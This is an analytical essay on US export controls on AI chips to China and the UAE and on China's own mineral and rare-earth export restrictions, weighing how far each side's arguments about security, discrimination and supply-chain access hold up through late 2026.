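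Beijing's best evidence against the US case comes from the chips Washington has agreed to let companies sell to China. Nvidia designed the H20 for that market to comply with the 2023 US export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the government said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

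On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. That week the Justice Department was publicising its case against Hsu's network, which had smuggled the same chip. The US attorney in the case, Nicholas Ganjei, called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, set the terms. An exporter could get a case-by-case review if:

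- The chip was below 21,000 TPP, with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reaches about 15,800 and 4,800.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stayed at or below half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale would not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- The buyer screened its own remote users, and the sale complied with the existing bans on military end users.
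- An independent US laboratory tested a sample from each shipment before it left the United States.

Some of these terms address military use, but the volume cap and the protection of American orders are meant to keep the US ahead, which fits its argument about the lead reasonably well. The H200 was also a generation old by then, with less than half the TPP of Nvidia's B200, so the US could allow its sale and still keep the best chips at home.

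The fee is much harder to justify on security grounds, because paying it does not make a chip any less useful to an army. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Trump said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This could be a security argument if Chinese developers who depend on American chips are easier to restrain later, but it is also a commercial argument.

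AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government collected about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without giving a reason. Beijing had been limiting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because it had not approved large-scale deliveries. By autumn 2026, then, China's own government was a bigger obstacle to sales of this chip than Washington was, and the Chinese ministries do not mention this in their complaints about US controls.

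### The exception for the United Arab Emirates

Diplomacy and investment played a larger part in a US rule of 10 July 2026 on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 among them, along with American companies such as Amazon and xAI. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, says press reports overstated the change, because US officials still have to approve each recipient by name.

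The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives security reasons first: the UAE had helped the United States against Iran, and a US export-control officer works there to prevent diversion. It also mentions that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. The two approved Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status.

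The rule includes a one-sentence commitment to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company, and gives no reason for it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. Nobody has shown that the investment influenced the rule, but favourable treatment for a named company is difficult to defend as risk assessment without a stated security reason.

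These decisions show that Washington bases access to chips on money and diplomatic favour as well as security, but they don't show that the controls began as commercial protection. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, some 13% of its revenue, and a government trying to maximise Nvidia's sales would not have restricted them at all. American AI developers gain more, because the controls hold back their Chinese competitors. Most plausibly, the controls started as an effort to keep a strategic lead, which has both military and commercial value, and since 2025 the Trump administration has also used them as a bargaining tool. Beijing is right about the bargaining, but that doesn't settle whether Chinese access to a million advanced chips would be dangerous.

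### What the controls have done

Most public estimates date from 2025 or early 2026, before H200s reached China in large numbers. For models, the research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese systems had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It combined the results of many tests into a single scale, then measured how much earlier an American model had reached each Chinese model's score. Test scores may not match the models' usefulness at work. The estimate also can't show how large the gap would be without the controls, since money, talent and data matter too. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is some evidence that the controls matter, but a seven-month lead is a modest result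 if they are meant to secure a lasting one.

The gap in hardware is much wider. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their global dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers 500 AI supercomputers identified from public sources, perhaps 10% to 20% of the world total. Chinese owners had become more secretive, so the Chinese share may be too low. The dataset also counts machines by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia or elsewhere.

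Estimates of China's own chip output differ even more. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research company SemiAnalysis later expected about 800,000. Part of the difference comes from chip parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. Chip counts also don't measure quality. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on the controls in the Biden administration, multiplied production estimates by each chip's speed. He concluded that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall. His figures depend on Huawei's published plans and on guesses about how many of its chips would work.

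Even so, Chinese suppliers have gained at home. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that homemade chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Critics of the controls had predicted this, reasoning that companies that couldn't buy from Nvidia would have to buy from Huawei. But Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, and its own limits on H200 imports also pushed buyers toward domestic chips, so the US controls aren't the only cause.

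The costs to American companies are easier to see. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on unsold H20s and related commitments after the April 2025 decision. In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues estimated that US suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers became subject to export controls. They compared share prices around each announcement, so the estimate reflects what investors expected at the time. It also covers many technologies besides AI chips.

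The restrictions have had mixed effects on companies in third countries. ASML cannot sell its most advanced machines to China, yet China's share of its sales rose to over a third in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought older models while they still could. These purchases may only have brought forward future orders. There is no public estimate of what Malaysian or Brazilian data centres will lose under the November 2026 rule, because the rule is too recent.

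### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed at a meeting in June, bringing the total to over 20 countries. At that meeting, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance and announced Pax Pass, a platform to help AI supply-chain products move between countries.

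In November 2026 ten of the governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared effort. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The plans also include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, though Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises questions about how governments will pay for and supervise them.

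The 2023 Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Pax Silica is exclusive in the ordinary sense, since Washington chooses partners it trusts and China is not one of them. There is less evidence that it obstructs other countries. Members have mostly promised to invest together and protect their own technology. They can still work with Beijing, and Qatar, a member, also signed the WAICO agreement. Membership does not guarantee American chips either. Singapore was an early member, but the November rule still included it among the five countries given new licence requirements.

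Members describe the group as protection against dependence on suppliers that could cut them off. China's controls on minerals make that concern reasonable, and mines or refineries outside China would reduce the danger without taking anything from Chinese AI developers. But if the working groups agreed on shared export controls that denied China chips or chipmaking equipment, Beijing's description of the group would be accurate, whatever the members' reasons.

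## China's own export restrictions, and how far other governments accept its principle

The 2023 Initiative's sentence on supply chains applies to China too. China doesn't make leading AI chips, so it can't cut off the world's supply of them. Its leverage is over metals and magnets that chipmakers and their equipment suppliers need, and it has used that leverage more often since the Initiative than before.

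### Gallium and germanium

China began requiring licences for all exports of gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, eleven weeks before Xi announced the Initiative. Gallium goes into power-supply chips and some of the lasers that link servers in data centres, and germanium goes into optical fibre. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half its germanium.

On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, the Commerce Ministry singled out the United States for export restrictions. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) summarises the main clause, under which China would in principle not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check graphite exports more strictly. The full notice, which Guangxi News (2026) reprinted, also bans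 exports of any dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to the US military. In it, the ministry threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the restricted goods on to American buyers.

The licences had already stopped the trade. Reuters reported that Chinese customs data showed no gallium or germanium shipments to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. The December notice is the hardest of China's mineral controls to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative, because it openly discriminates against the United States and restricts resale by companies in other countries.

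### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Manufacturers use some of them in magnets that stay strong at high temperatures, for electric motors and missiles. Chipmakers also use some in sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which they deposit thin films on chips.

In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. According to the law firm Jones Day (2025), the October rules extended China's controls to certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, and separately restricted exports of the technology for mining and processing rare earths.

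*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to ship listed foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets, or parts containing the magnets from one foreign country to another. The requirement applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, so a $500 motor would have needed a licence if it contained 50 cents' worth of them. The US threshold for American content in foreign-made goods is usually 25%, or 10% for embargoed countries, although the US sets no minimum for some chipmaking equipment.

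The rule is less clear about finished machines. Its list of goods covers only "parts, components, and modules", but a form that sellers had to pass on to their customers applied the 0.1% test to complete products too. A chipmaking machine that sells for $200 million would have to contain $200,000 worth of the listed metals to be covered, and it may well contain less. Its motors could still have needed licences when the supplier shipped them to the machine's maker.

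Under a second test, goods made abroad could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare-earth technology went into making them. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, compares this test to the US foreign direct product rule, which applies the same idea to American technology.

The notice also has a clause on advanced chips and AI. Beijing would have decided case by case on exports used to develop or make:

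- logic chips (processors) at 14 nanometres or below;
- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- equipment and materials for making either kind of chip;
- AI with potential military uses.

Almost every chip that developers use to train large models is more advanced than 14 nanometres. The clause therefore potentially let Beijing block some materials going to any factory that makes these chips, including TSMC's. It resembles the US rules of October 2022, which also set thresholds by process node and number of memory layers.

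### The truce, and its renewal in November 2026

The notice's provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures, including these provisions, from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026 (Chen and Woo, 2025).

The United States described a bigger concession than China has put into law. According to Fortune (2025), the White House said China would also effectively remove the controls it had imposed in April 2025. But Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths. China may have made those licences easier to get.

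On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Commerce Ministry extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no other details. On 24 November the ministry also extended the suspension of the US-only mineral ban to 27 January.

The second extension is more revealing, because it came eight days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips and a week after Beijing threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension run out. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the Shenzhen summit. But both extensions are short, so Beijing could bring the controls back within weeks.

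### Measures against the United States and Japan in 2026

On 5 August 2026 China announced countermeasures to US restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies, drones, routers and other products. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists case-by-case reviews for exports of drones and drone technology to the United States, a ban on dealings with six US entities, and a national security review of imported printers and copiers. China called the package "overall restrained", and little of it affects the AI supply chain. But China announced the printer review while accusing Washington of overstretching national security. The concern has some basis, since printers can leak documents, but US officials raise much the same concern about Chinese routers.

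The measures against Japan came out of a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any other user who might strengthen it, again with penalties for people in third countries who passed the goods on. In February it added 20 Japanese organisations to its export-control list. Press reports said China was also holding back rare earths from civilian companies in Japan, which would go beyond the published ban. The Commerce Ministry said civilian users would not be affected. If the reports were right, the AI supply chain could be affected, because Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking material.

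### Pressure on chip buyers, and possible limits on models

Beijing has also discouraged its own companies from buying American chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Reuters reported two months later that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing published neither instruction as a formal rule. The Nvidia H200 chips left waiting in Hong Kong in 2026 make the reports more believable.

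This pressure doesn't stop any other country from developing AI, so it doesn't clearly breach the 2023 Initiative. But it makes it harder for Beijing to argue that Washington is depriving Chinese companies of chips they want, at least for the chips that Washington now allows Nvidia to sell.

Limits on Chinese AI models would matter more to other countries. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, mentions media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models. She says it is unclear whether the motive is safety or a fear of losing know-how. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI at the conference, and no published rule restricts foreigners' access to these models. China has been able to control some AI exports since 2020, when it began requiring export licences for technologies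 such as recommendation algorithms. A new restriction would mostly affect future models, because users can keep running those they have already downloaded.

The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, 2023 | All countries | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, 2024 | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
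| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military, 2024 | United States | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | All countries | In force |
| Rare-earth rules, October 2025 | All countries | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for military use, January 2026 | Japan | Apparently in force |
| Drone export reviews, August 2026 | United States | In force |
| Instructions not to buy US chips | Chinese companies | Reported, no published rule |
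| Limits on open models | Foreign users | Reported as possible |

### Beijing's defence

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) answered most of the criticism in October 2025, mainly by arguing that the controls were lawful licensing. It said they "are not export bans" and that compliant applications for civil use could get approval. That is a fair description of the October rules as written, but it is wrong about the December 2024 notice, under which refusal was the normal outcome.

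Licensing can also disrupt trade without a formal ban. In June 2025 CLEPA, the European car-parts association, said that China had granted only about a quarter of its members' several hundred applications under the April rules, and that some production lines had shut down. The applications were mostly for civilian uses. If licensing is acceptable because it isn't a ban, Washington can defend its chip controls the same way, since it also reviews applications for many chips case by case.

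The controls are lawful under Chinese law but harder to defend under international trade law. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas and duties on rare earths in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. China had argued that it was conserving a scarce resource. It would presumably defend the newer controls under the security exception, as the United States defends its own. The more narrowly China interprets that exception in its complaint against Washington, the weaker this defence of its mineral controls would be.

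Beijing's second argument was non-proliferation. The Gansu provincial government's *China defends rare earth export controls* quotes the ministry on the military importance of medium and heavy rare earths. This is the best part of the defence, because missiles and radar do use them. But it explains refusing military buyers much better than it explains applying a 0.1% threshold to ordinary motors. It is also odd that Beijing suspended the new rules in a trade truce if foreign armies' access to these materials was dangerous enough to justify worldwide licensing.

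The ministry also accused Washington of "textbook double standards", according to The Express Tribune, pointing out that the US control list had over 3,000 items and China's about 900. The charge is fair, although the number of items is a poor measure of their importance when one country refines nearly all of a metal. He Yongqian, the ministry's spokesperson, said the controls were "not targeted at any specific country or region", as China Today reported. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) read them as partly a response to recent US restrictions and partly an improvement to China's own system. The timing supports that reading. The United States had announced its affiliates rule, with a 50% ownership threshold, ten days before the October notice, which included a 50% test of its own.

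Retaliation might justify controls on exports to the United States, but it is a poor reason to require a Korean magnet maker to get Beijing's permission before selling to a German customer.

### The six claims, applied to China

The October rules are similar enough to US chip controls that Beijing's six claims against Washington can be applied to them directly.

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction is the most clearly justified, because the notice would have regulated sales between foreign companies, with a threshold for most goods far lower than Washington's. Beijing had set a date for enforcing this part, though it can say that it never did.

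The charge of overstretching national security also applies to China, about as well as it does to the United States. The notice limits its AI category to work with potential military uses but sets no such limit for chips, so a factory making processors for phones would have faced the same case-by-case review as one making them for weapons.

Discrimination is the weakest charge, because the October rules covered exports to every country. In this respect they were more even-handed than the US controls. Officials could still have favoured some countries when granting licences, but China suspended the rules before anyone could tell whether they would.

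The rules gave Beijing the power to hold up other countries' chip production, but there is no public evidence that it refused anyone an AI-related licence under them. If merely holding that power violates an equal right to develop AI, then China violated it. Otherwise, the answer depends on how Beijing would have used the rules.

The ministry predicted that the effect on supply chains would be "very limited". Nobody can test that for the provisions that never took effect, but the shortages after April 2025 are a reason to doubt it. The rules certainly added uncertainty. Companies had less than two months to prepare, then got a one-year suspension and later a two-month one.

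The last claim, that controls protect a technological lead, fits the separate restrictions on rare-earth technology better than it fits Notice 61. Those restrictions make it harder for other countries to build refineries and magnet factories, and so to stop depending on China. The commercial benefit to China is obvious, though a non-proliferation motive is possible here too.

### Support at WAICO and APEC

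China's own export controls don't seem to have deterred many governments from joining its diplomatic efforts. WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, but no government or major news report appears to name any G7 or EU member, India or South Korea among them. The organisation therefore seems to lack most of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, whose agreement would matter most for supply.

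Signing the WAICO agreement is also weak evidence of support for Beijing's principle, since the agreement apparently contains no promise of open supply. Many governments seem happy to accept offers from both sides. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica group within a month. They also report that 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunities in June, slightly more than signed the WAICO agreement in July.

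The November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Shenzhen was a harder test, because APEC works by consensus and its 21 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as China. All 21 adopted the leaders' main text, the Shenzhen Outlook (Thailand Business News, *APEC leaders adopt Shenzhen Outlook to accelerate digital trade*, 2026).

The text, published by APEC (2026), mentions supply chains several times but never an AI supply chain. The leaders promise to maintain "resilient supply chains, particularly for essential goods", keep trade corridors open and address chokepoints. Energy is the only essential good they name in that passage. They also recognise the importance of transparency about measures that may disrupt supply chains. That could apply to both countries' export controls, but would only require governments to be open about them.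 The text doesn't mention export controls, equal rights to AI or non-discrimination. A separate APEC leaders' statement on digital and emerging technologies (2026) covers jobs, skills and the use of technology, but not access to chips.

Sputnik's *APEC CEO Summit Calls for Renewed Commitment to Free Trade Environment* (2026) reports that business leaders in Shenzhen asked APEC in a document to recommit to a free, non-discriminatory and predictable trading environment. They were talking about trade in general.

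The leaders' text leaves out "non-discriminatory", even though China hosted in 2026 and APEC leaders had used the word before. In 2023, when the United States hosted the summit in San Francisco, they promised a "free, open, fair, non-discriminatory" trade and investment environment. The 2026 drafts aren't public, so it is impossible to tell whether Beijing asked for the word or who objected to it. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks, described the members' focus on AI as safe deployment and responsible use. Members can agree on those aims much more easily than on who may buy chips.

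### What developing countries want

Developing countries have endorsed something close to Beijing's principle. In September 2023, a month before Xi announced the Initiative, the Group of 77, a UN bloc of 134 developing countries, met with China in Havana. Their declaration rejected "technological monopolies" and other unfair practices that hinder developing countries' technological progress. Beijing can reasonably claim that many governments share its complaint, although the declaration they supported was general and required nothing of them.

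Tanner and colleagues report that the UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue on AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These were governments of all kinds, so the ranking is an imperfect guide to what poorer countries want, but it fits with requests from leaders such as Cambodia's Hun Manet for access to models and computing power.

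A non-discriminatory chip market would meet only part of that demand. A country without reliable electricity or trained engineers gains little from being allowed to buy Nvidia chips on the same terms as Germany, and it may not be able to afford them. China's training places and open models are more useful to it in the short term, even if Beijing never wins the argument about export controls.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls WAICO's offer "more attractive than most" of China's attempts to found technology organisations. She also sees the organisation as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology, and regards the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare chance for China to create global dependence on them. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that the effort is working.

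Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, puts more weight on the fear of exclusion. She argues that China's promise to protect developing countries from being left out probably matters more than Washington appreciates to governments without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of them. But she doubts that Beijing would put equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. For example, she can't imagine it supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

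The two views are compatible, because a government can depend on a Chinese supplier and still be better off than with no supplier. If the government runs an open Chinese model on its own computers, Beijing can't switch the model off, although it could withhold the next version. Renting Chinese computing power is riskier, as Japan's experience of export restrictions during a political dispute suggests.
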